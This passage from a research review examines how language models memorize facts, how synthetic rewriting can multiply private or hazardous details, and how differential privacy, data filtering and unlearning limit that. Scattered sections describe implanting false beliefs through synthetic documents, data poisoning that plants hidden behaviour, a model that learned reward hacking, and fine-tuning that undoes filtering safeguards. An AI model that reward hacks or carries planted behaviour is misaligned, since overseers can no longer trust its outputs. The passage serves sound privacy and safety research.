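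Wei and colleagues trained another pair of models on different paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each one kept all the details. When the prompt supplied the rest of the original biography and a list of candidates, the larger model's accuracy was 100 percent with identical copies and 89 percent with paraphrases. When the prompt gave only a name, the larger model did better with paraphrases at high copy counts. The smaller model didn't benefit in the same way, and could not produce details from paraphrased biographies in its own words.

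Paraphrase thus shifted the larger model from reciting toward answering, as it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but this time during ordinary pretraining. The batches held about 2 million tokens, far more than in the biography experiments. Small batches therefore can't be a general requirement for paraphrase to help, although the work of Lee, Huang and colleagues might suggest that they are.

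Wei and colleagues also inserted reworded MMLU questions with their correct answers, but both models scored no better than chance on the original questions. The answers in MMLU are option letters, which mean nothing without the list of options, so the models may have had little to carry over from one wording to another.

Even identical copies of a test item in the training data can fail to help a model answer that item in a new format. The researchers inserted some items from WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses the word that fits a gap in a sentence, as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the models on the same items as sentences with the gap filled in, accuracy was worse than on items the models had never seen, and it fell further as the number of copies rose.

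### Thresholds, corpus size and timing

The Hubble models also show how much an estimate of memorization depends on the measure. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had a clearly different loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies in its training data than on passages it hadn't seen. With exact continuation as the measure, a difference appeared only at 16 copies or more. In another test, the models chose between two sentences with the same meaning, one of which had been in the training data. They began to favor the wording they had trained on after as few as four copies, far fewer than one would expect them to need to recite a passage.

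For the smaller model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership test based on loss scored 0.51 on biographies with one copy, barely above chance. The score was 0.70 with 16 copies and 0.93 with 64. These scores show no obvious point where memorization starts. An exact-match test imposes a threshold by requiring every token in the ending to be correct.

The same number of copies had less effect when Wei and colleagues spread them over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Models showed no memorization of the inserted texts at the end of training if the texts appeared only in the first quarter, but memorized more when the texts appeared in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout. A model that fails to recite a text after such a delay may still retain traces of it, since O'Neill and colleagues found that forgotten facts can keep much of their gain in probability.

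### Models trained with and without a text

Counterfactual memorization avoids counting text that any good model could predict. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2021. Researchers train many models on random parts of a dataset, then compare those that trained on a text $x$ with those that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[M(\theta, x) \mid x \in D\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[M(\theta, x) \mid x \notin D\right]$$

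Here $D$ is the part of the data that a model trained on, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over models. $M$ measures how well a model predicts the text, for example by the share of tokens it gets right. A number sequence that every model can continue correctly scores zero. Carlini and colleagues rejected this method for large models because it can require hundreds or thousands of training runs.

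A widely restated fact also scores close to zero. Suppose that 1,000 documents state where Dante was born, each in its own words, and that every model trains on a random half of them. Models that trained on one particular document $x$ have read about 500.5 statements of the fact on average, and the others about 499.5. Let $M$ be accuracy on a question about the fact, and suppose that it rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents, roughly as Kandpal and colleagues found for BLOOM. The score is then

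$$10 \log_{10} \frac{500.5}{499.5} \approx 0.009 \text{ points}$$

On the same curve, a model with about 500 relevant documents in its training data answers roughly 42 percent of such questions correctly. It has clearly learned many of these facts from that data, but no single document made a measurable difference.

Exact copies cause the same problem, but treating all copies of a text as one example and removing them together can solve it. If the 1,000 documents were reprints of one article, this would remove every statement of the fact, and the score would be high. If they were 1,000 different wordings, removing one would still leave the other 999, and the score would stay near zero. Two models could know the fact equally well and receive very different scores only because one learned it from copies and the other from rewordings.

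The low score correctly reflects how little the model depends on one particular text, but it is misleading if read as a measure of what the model knows. To measure that, researchers would have to retrain the model without any document that states the fact, as Kandpal and colleagues tried to do.

### Memorization in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, express memorization as an amount of information. They ask how much shorter a description of a text becomes if one has the trained model, beyond what a reference model already provides. In practice the reference is usually a larger model trained on much more data. Their estimate for a text $x$ works out to

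$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid \text{trained model})}{P(x \mid \text{reference model})}\right)$$

If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the trained model gives it 1 in 4, the trained model has memorized 8 bits of it. If both give it 1 in 4, the trained model has memorized 0 bits. Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorization and count the rest as generalization. They note that counterfactual memorization is a special case in which the reference model comes from the same family as the trained model.

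They trained small models on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalize, to measure how much a model can store. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight, higher than the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for names and facts, but the data and calculations differ. Random sequences have no meaning to reword, so this limit doesn't measure whether a model can use what it stores.

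Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. With very little data, the models could complete every passage from its first 32 tokens. With more data, the share of training passages they completed fell until it was almost the same as for passages they had never seen. At that point the successes reflected general skill at predicting text, so counting exact matches would have overestimated memorization. The test can also underestimate memorization. In some models, membership inference reached a score of 0.97 although no passage was extractable.

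Rewordings of one fact can distort an estimate of total memorization in bits in two ways. If the reference model also knows the fact, the estimate counts it as generalization, however the trained model learned it. If the reference model doesn't know the fact, adding up the scores of individual passages can count it many times. Morris and colleagues prove that this sum can't exceed the total information a model has memorized, but their proof assumes that the passages are independent, and rewordings of one fact aren't. If the fact is worth 10 bits and the model has learned it, each of a thousand rewordings can score up to 10 bits for it, so the sum could reach 10,000 bits for something the model needs to store only once. Removing exact duplicates, as Morris and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this.

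## Synthetic rewriting of private and hazardous facts

Developers who rewrite documents for training often want a model to learn facts that appear only once or twice. Yang and colleagues designed EntiGraph for such facts, including those in small private collections. But a case file may contain a patient's diagnosis, and a technical report may contain a detail that could help someone do harm. If rewriting makes rare facts easier to learn, it should make these private and hazardous facts easier to learn too.

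This is an inference, and it depends on three assumptions: that a model learns little from the single original statement, that the rewritten texts still contain the fact, and that a model can learn it from them well enough to answer questions. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly in separate experiments. The evidence for the first is fairly clear. In the smaller model that Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens, a biography that appeared once had almost no detectable effect.

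### From one sentence to many

EntiGraph expanded an average article 350-fold, from 5,000 tokens to about 1.7 million. The number of new texts that state a particular fact depends on how the method picks its topics. EntiGraph's first prompt asks for names and people before places and concepts, so a patient in a case file would probably be on the list. If the list has 30 entries, including the patient and the diagnosis, one pair and 28 triples contain both. The rewriter could then receive up to 29 requests to explain how the patient relates to the diagnosis. Each request also includes the whole file, so the diagnosis may appear in other texts too.

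Deduplication would probably keep all of these texts, because they are new strings that share few long passages. An exact-match audit against the original wording would also miss the problem, because the model was trained only on the rewritten texts. Checking against the rewritten texts could fail as well, since a model that learned a diagnosis from 29 differently worded texts could state it in words that match none of them. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, found that almost all studies of memorization used exact matching. They describe an experiment that evaded such tests by changing the style of a model's output, and note that even putting double spaces between words would be enough.

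### What a privacy guarantee is worth after rewriting

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one part of the training data can affect the trained model. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible results and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one privacy unit, such as one training example. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. They consider values below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. The term $\delta$ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise.

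Suppose that a private fact appears in $k$ examples. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$, and each step can change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Leaving out $\delta$,

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k) \in S]$$

If a person's fact appears in $k$ examples, a guarantee of strength $\varepsilon$ per example weakens to $k\varepsilon$ for that person, a rule called group privacy. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, point out that $\delta$ grows as well. Applying the per-example guarantee $k$ times, once for each example, multiplies $\delta$ by $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$.

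*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained under differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a fact was in $k$ training sequences or in none. Ignoring $\delta$, the attacker can become at most $e^{k\varepsilon}/(1+e^{k\varepsilon})$ certain that it was in the data, and with $\varepsilon = 2$ this limit quickly approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

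| Sequences that state the fact | Strength of the guarantee | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | over 99.999% |

Seven is realistic even without rewriting, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues say they count such repeats as separate units. At thirteen sequences, the enlarged $\delta$ exceeds 1 and the inequality no longer guarantees anything, so it would give no guarantee for a patient's diagnosis that appears in 29 texts.

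The inequality only limits the worst case, so a weaker guarantee doesn't mean that the model leaks the fact. Chua and colleagues also use a tighter calculation available for this type of training. But the developer could no longer cite the figure of 2 as protection for the patient.

Protecting each person instead of each example avoids the problem. In one method that Chua and colleagues tested, each update draws a random group of people, averages the model changes computed from each person's records, and caps the size of that average before adding noise. Someone with thousands of records then has no more influence than someone with one. In their collection of Enron emails, for example, the median sender had 2 records and the most active had 5,049.

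A developer could also treat all the rewritings of one source document as a single unit. The guarantee would then be the same for 29 rewritings as for 2,900, provided the developer records which source each text came from. However, it would cover each document separately, and a patient may appear in several. Ponomareva and colleagues note that datasets almost never identify every person an example concerns, and give the example of a family whose members each write about one relative's illness. If the illness appears in five people's data, even a per-person guarantee weakens fivefold for that relative.

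Processing a differentially private output further causes no additional privacy loss, as long as the processing doesn't use the original data. A developer could therefore generate synthetic records under differential privacy first and then rewrite them any number of times. EntiGraph doesn't follow this order, because it consults the source for every text it generates.

Training a model to protect private data also reduces its factual knowledge. Sinha and colleagues found no memorized passages when they tested their protected model on about a million training samples, but it scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, against 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of about the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that the protected model was also less factually accurate when writing about science, at 39.5 percent against 50.4. Gemma 3 has a newer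 design and training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Still, a method that limits the influence of single examples can be expected to suppress useful rare facts along with private ones.

### What synthetic text reveals about its sources

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested whether synthetic text reveals which records it came from. They took collections of movie reviews or news articles and inserted about half of 1,000 test passages, known as canaries, into each, repeating every inserted canary twelve times. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each collection and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. An attacker who saw only the synthetic collection had to guess which canaries the model had trained on.

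The best attack counted how often pairs of words occurred together. It scored 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news, where 0.5 is chance. Attackers with access to the model itself scored at least 0.91. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model. The synthetic text contained very little verbatim copying, and four-word strings from a canary were about as common in it whether or not the model had been trained on that canary. The attack therefore revealed little about a record beyond the fact that it had been used.

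A model that rewrites private records has each one in its prompt, which makes disclosure easier than when a model trains on the records and then writes new ones. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) studied rewriting in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, using six public collections. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite a random half of the records in each, with instructions not to copy sentences or include identifying information. They looked for details that belonged to only one original record and reappeared in the synthetic text. The other half served as a control, since details from those records could reappear only by coincidence or because Gemini already knew them.

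In a collection called Postings, 116 identifying details came from the rewritten half and 5 from the control half. Postings contained about 33,000 unique identifying details, so if half of them were in the rewritten records, only about 0.7 percent survived. In a finance collection, 17 came from the rewritten half and 14 from the control half, which is no evidence of a leak.

However, removing names and numbers didn't make the records anonymous. Amin and colleagues could tell which unusual records Gemini had rewritten by comparing each record's meaning with that of the nearest synthetic text. This attack scored 0.93 on newspaper comments and 0.86 on tweets, while the word-pair attack scored 0.51 on both. One comment accused particular football clubs of being owned by drug cartels, and the rewritten version repeated the accusation against the same clubs in other words.

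Each record had only one rewriting, so the study didn't test multiplication. If a detail survives each rewriting independently with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ rewritings contains it is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.007$, the chance that a given detail leaks at least once is 18 percent for 29 rewritings and 91 percent for 350. Real failures probably aren't independent, since some details are much harder to spot than others. That would concentrate the leaks in fewer details, with more repetitions of each. Even with 350 rewritings, a detail would appear only two or three times on average, so an instruction to remove personal information still prevents most of the exposures.

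Protecting the generator worked better. When Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the finance records without differential privacy, 492 details from the training half reappeared, compared with 271 from the control half. With differential privacy at a fairly weak setting ($\varepsilon = 10$), the counts were 15 and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Thousands of documents for one claim

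Synthetic document fine-tuning provides more direct evidence of what a model can learn from many varied texts. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that present it as true, and train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) based their version on earlier work at Anthropic. For each of 24 false claims, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, totaling about 20 million tokens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these and an equal number of ordinary web documents. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

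The model usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. To test the effect of diversity, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of a single description. Diversity made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but a model trained on more varied documents was much more likely to use the claim elsewhere. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it used that temperature in code for a smart oven.

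With the number of training steps fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents many times taught the more plausible claims about as well as using a larger, more varied set. For one implausible claim, however, acceptance fell from 80 to 50 percent when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000. Limiting the number of rewritings per source may therefore offer little protection if the developer trains on them for many passes.

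A private fact is probably easier to teach than most of these claims, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it. EntiGraph produced 1.7 million tokens for an average article, which is within the range where models adopted the claims that Slocum and colleagues tested. But those tokens cover everything in the article, whereas Slocum and colleagues wrote every document to support one claim.

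Most of the implanted beliefs survived a warning that the model had just been trained on something false, and a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. The least plausible claims held up worse. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), beliefs trained on 10,000 documents per fact also withstood pushback better than beliefs from a method that supplies the claim in the prompt. Telling a model to disregard a private fact may therefore do little to undo the effects of training on it.

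Changing behavior seems harder than implanting facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to keep a model that learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how its work is scored, from misbehaving in other ways. The experiment used about 56,000 documents, totaling 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This was ten times the text Slocum and colleagues used for each claim, but the attempt failed.

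### How rewriting spreads errors

A rewriter can also invent claims. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to reduce it by including the source document in every request. The experiments on false claims suggest that a model would learn a plausible invented claim as readily as a true one. In those experiments, it made almost no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

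When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents, belief rose most when they made the documents agree with one another and state the claim more directly. Errors that differ from one rewriting to the next should therefore do less damage than one error that keeps recurring. Methods that first extract a list of facts and then write from it are especially exposed to recurring errors, because if the list gives the wrong diagnosis, every text based on that entry may repeat it. EntiGraph includes the source in every request, which gives the rewriter a chance to get the fact right each time.

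In an example from Amin and colleagues, one original record describes Richard Hunt, a childcare worker born on July 19, 1954 to Lance and Gabrielle Hunt. The closest synthetic record describes a childcare worker of the same name, born on October 11, 1946 to Jeremy and Laura Hunt. This record may be about another person, or Gemini may have replaced the original details to hide them. These people are fictitious, but if a rewriter replaced the details in a real person's record and kept the name, a model could learn false facts about that person.

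### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Rewriting loses some facts even when the rewriter isn't told to remove them, and many private facts are minor details, which are lost most easily. But these losses offer little protection when a fact goes through many rewritings. Wang and colleagues measured a 73 percent survival rate for ordinary rewriting. At that rate, a fact would still appear in about 21 of 29 rewritings, unless the rewriter leaves it out every time.

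Some pretraining experiments found that paraphrases had only a small advantage over an equal number of exact copies. This result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a developer who rewrites a case file replaces one statement with many. Even if rewording had no advantage over copying, 29 exposures should teach a fact better than one exposure. Deduplication would remove 28 of 29 identical copies, but it doesn't remove rewordings.

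The training setting matters more. A model may retain little from twenty-nine exposures to a fact spread over trillions of tokens, since most of what it learns from each can fade before the next. The risk that it retains the fact is greater when an organization trains a finished model on a small rewritten collection, where the same facts return every few steps.

The closest measurement for personal details comes from the Hubble models, where paraphrased biographies helped the larger model, but not the smaller one, supply details from a name alone. Wei and colleagues compared equal numbers of texts, so their result shows that rewording can make personal details easier to extract, but not how much easier extraction becomes when a developer turns one record into hundreds.

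### Hazardous knowledge

Differential privacy does little to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge. It limits what the model learns from any one person or document, but lets it learn what many of them have in common. That includes a dangerous method that appears in several independent publications, even if the method is rare overall.

Rewriting may also help more with hazardous knowledge than with a birth date, because using hazardous knowledge often means connecting several pieces of information. Auxiliary views helped most with such tasks in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But a rewriter might refuse such material or leave out the dangerous part, which would weaken the effect.

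None of the rewriting experiments described above used hazardous documents, so applying their results to hazardous knowledge means extrapolating from harmless facts. Slocum and colleagues mention work with the opposite aim, in which O'Brien and colleagues (2025) explored using synthetic documents to corrupt a model's knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses. Researchers could safely measure the effect of rewriting by inventing technical procedures, putting each in one document, varying the number of rewritings, and testing whether the trained model can carry out the steps as well as name them.

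## Limiting what a model knows by controlling its data

Developers can try to keep a fact out of a model in three ways. Deduplication compares strings and deletes repeated ones. Filtering deletes documents or single tokens based on their subject. Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained on the fact, without changing the data.

Deduplication removes repeated text but can leave the facts it contains elsewhere in the data. Suppose a fact appears in 900 near-copies of one article and in 100 other documents, each with its own wording. Perfect deduplication would delete 899 of the near-copies and leave all 101 wordings. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) cites experiments in which deduplication reduced memorized outputs, but a model could still learn this fact from the remaining documents. Some developers handle memorization and unwanted information separately. The *Beam Model Technical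 Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorization, and using other filters to delete or redact personal data.

A filter can remove a fact from the training data only if it catches every text that states or implies that fact. Companies reveal little about how well their filters do this. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI saying that it filtered an open model's training data for hazardous biological knowledge, and a researcher complaining that such companies share almost no details. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller public experiments.

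### How much filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their keyword filter deleted every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, or 8.4 percent of the web documents. A less strict version ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it labeled harmless.

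They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. A second test hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing scores 25 percent on both. Training ended with 50 billion tokens of selected text, which they filtered separately.

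| Filter for web text | Filter for final stage | Multiple choice | Hidden options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

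The filtered models lost nearly all of their lead over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept half to two-thirds of it on multiple choice. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the low scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by only about two points. General ability hardly suffered, since MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points.

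Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a small classifier and trained models without the documents that scored above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because the margin above random guessing, which would score 25 percent, fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code and general knowledge.

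Deleting whole documents can waste good text, since an article about indoor farming may mention a foodborne illness in just one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the stronger of their two variants, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model never had to predict. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, so the large difference in predicting medical text is a poor guide to how many exam questions a model can answer. Scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight loss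 in biology with token filtering.

The effect of filtering grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found it for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports it for models trained on protein sequences. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general patterns of language, which it can get from other texts. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when documents on that subject are missing.

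### How the effect holds up under later training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 305 million tokens of papers on the removed subject and found that the filtered models resisted such training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these added safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Maiwald and colleagues view the same runs less favorably, as showing that a model can regain the lost performance within 305 million tokens, which is little compared with pretraining.

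In other experiments, filtering was much easier to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about a billion weights. After training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering single tokens raised the number needed to 0.23 million. Their own method raised it to 2.09 million by adding regular training steps that made the removed texts less probable, but this somewhat reduced the model's knowledge of biology.

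These numbers are far below 305 million, probably in part because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts, but it needs the facts to answer expert questions. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied how quickly a model learns withheld knowledge once the missing data is restored. They trained a 7-billion-weight model with documents about the programming language Rust cut to 3 percent of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. When the documents were restored, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed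 to reach the same accuracy.

They also withheld statements of countries' capitals, leaving the text in place but skipping the tokens that named the capital during training. The further such a model had progressed on everything else, the less data it later needed to learn the capitals. At the last checkpoint, two models needed 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the data a new model would need. Learning false capitals, assigned to countries at random, took 12 times as much data as learning the true ones. The models had therefore already learned something about the true capitals from the rest of the text.

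Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training restored nearly all of the performance protein models had lost to filtering, though larger models needed more compute. Filtering also affects only what a model stores in its weights, so the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could still answer questions about a passage in their prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding synthetic documents with false statements about the removed subject. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological terms, which helps with guessing, and that documents altered separately didn't produce a coherent false belief. The second explanation fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that belief rises most when synthetic documents agree with one another.

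### Counting documents and counting wordings

Developers often judge a filter by the share of target documents it catches. *LittleLearner* (2026), for example, reports that a filter meant to limit a model to primary-school knowledge let through 2.48 percent of 6,000 passages for older pupils. The researchers also read the passages that got through and found only three with clearly advanced concepts, which is more informative than the percentage.

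The percentage of statements a filter catches can mislead when some statements of a fact are easier to catch than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter catches 99 percent of the near-copies of the imaginary fact from the beginning of this section but only 80 percent of the restatements.

| | Near-copies | Distinct restatements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
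| Deleted | 891 | 80 | 971 |
| Left | 9 | 20 | 29 |

The filter has deleted 97.1 percent of the documents. But 20 of the 29 that remain are distinct restatements, and the number of different wordings has fallen by only 79 percent, from 101 to 21. If varied wording is what makes a fact usable, the filter has achieved much less than the 97.1 percent figure suggests.

How much less depends on whether documents or distinct wordings count, which the web data of Kandpal and colleagues couldn't settle. If accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in documents, this filter lowers it by

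$$10 \log_{10}\frac{1000}{29} \approx 15.4 \text{ points}$$

and if it rises by 12.5 points for every tenfold increase in wordings, by

$$12.5 \log_{10}\frac{101}{21} \approx 8.5 \text{ points}$$

A second filter, which catches 97.1 percent of both near-copies and restatements, also leaves 29 documents. About 26 of them are near-copies, which count as one wording, and only 3 are restatements, so 4 wordings remain. If accuracy depends on the number of wordings, this filter lowers it by about 17.5 points, twice as much as the first filter, although both delete the same number of documents.

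The order of the steps also changes the filter's success rate. If the developer merges the near-copies first, the filter checks 101 documents and catches about 81 of them. The success rate is then 80 percent instead of 97 percent, and the lower figure is less misleading.

Two experiments give some support to these worries. Roland and colleagues labeled only half of their training data, so filtering left about half of the documents on the target subjects in place. The filtered models predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model after 85 percent of its training, so removing half of the documents achieved far less than half of the intended effect. A method that steers such text into a removable part of the network limited the models more, lowering that figure to 60 percent.

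Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can do well on synthetic test documents and still fail on real ones. They compared classifiers on documents that a language model had written as answers to harmful and harmless questions. When they added the best classifier to their filter as a second step, the filter stopped working, and scores on the harmful questions rose slightly. They suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Neither experiment separated copies from restatements, so the effect in the invented example remains untested.

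### Scattered survivors and indirect evidence

A filter may not have to catch everything. In a training set of 15.5 trillion tokens, 29 evenly spread documents would be about 530 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimate that the longest interval at which a model can still accumulate a fact is several times shorter than that. The Hubble models also learned less from the same number of copies when those copies were mixed into more text.

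Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, suggests the opposite. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to give a model a hidden behavior stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. If facts worked the same way, 29 survivors would be as dangerous in a huge training set as in a small one. However, planted documents usually tie an unusual trigger to one simple response, and nothing else in the data competes with that link. A fact in ordinary words competes with many similar facts, so it may need more exposures.

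Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at model sizes beyond those they tested, if very capable models can learn from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that passes a filter.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gives evidence that models can infer facts that no training text states. After training on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, a model could say that the unnamed city was Paris without writing out any reasoning. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models. The distances also fully determined the answer, whereas other documents may not contain enough information to work out a technical secret.

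Marosi and Antal put a number on the help that comes from other text. They compare models that are equally good at predicting everything else. If training keeps a share $f$ of the statements of a fact, the odds that the model gives to the right answer change by the factor

$$\frac{\text{odds with a share } f}{\text{odds with all statements}} = \frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the contribution of the rest of the data, measured in units of what all the direct statements contribute. If $\tau$ is zero, keeping 30 percent of the statements leaves 30 percent of the odds. For capitals in the 7-billion-weight models, this simple rule was off by 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. With $\tau$ taken from models that had trained on none of the statements, the error fell to 0.14.

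In the invented example, $f$ is 0.029. Suppose that the unfiltered model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. If no other text helped, filtering would lower the probability to about 21 percent. Marosi and Antal measured $\tau$ in detail in chess models, where it fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later. With these values, the probability after filtering would be 58 percent and 28 percent, respectively. Related text can therefore matter more than the surviving statements, but as the model improves, it replaces less of what direct statements would have taught.

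The formula treats all statements of a fact as interchangeable, so it can't distinguish copies from restatements, and Marosi and Antal tested it on capitals at only one share, 30 percent. They also left the withheld words in the text, where the model could read them, which may have helped it more than text without those words would have. But they saw a similar effect in chess models trained only on games without checks. When first shown a check, these models ranked the legal replies almost as well as models with full training.

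### Unlearning and reworded questions

Unlearning methods usually train a model to give worse answers on a chosen set of texts or questions. If the test then uses the same wording, a low score may only mean that the model has stopped responding to that wording.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a stricter test. The researchers ask for each fact in several wordings, use a language model to judge the answers, and count the fact as remembered if any answer is correct. Measured knowledge of the supposedly forgotten facts rose for every unlearning method, by up to 43 percent, which shows that testing with a single wording had made all the methods look more effective than they were.

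Part of this rise comes from the scoring, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to be right. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each wording would get at least one of ten independent wordings right 65 percent of the time. The score of the original model, which hadn't unlearned anything, also rose by 31 percent. On another set of questions, its score rose by 17 percent, and the scores of the unlearned models rose by 6 to 28 percent. The results therefore show clearly that tests with one wording overstate forgetting, but they are weaker evidence that unlearned knowledge depends on wording more than ordinary knowledge does. Comparing the scores with those of a model that never trained on the facts would help settle this.

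Newer studies have adopted similar tests. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores a model by its worst case across reworded questions for facts it should forget, and by its average for facts it should keep. It also replaces scores based on word overlap, since a correct answer can be worded differently. *SAUL* (2026) rewords the questions of TOFU, a test about invented authors, without copying more than three consecutive words, and uses the new versions only for testing.

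Not every method depends on the wording of the question. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and redirects its internal signals whenever a question touches on a chosen subject. A small Llama model using this method scored the same on original and reworded questions. But it worked less well when the researchers built the redirection from paraphrases of the texts to be forgotten. Because the weights don't change, the method blocks access to a fact without removing it.

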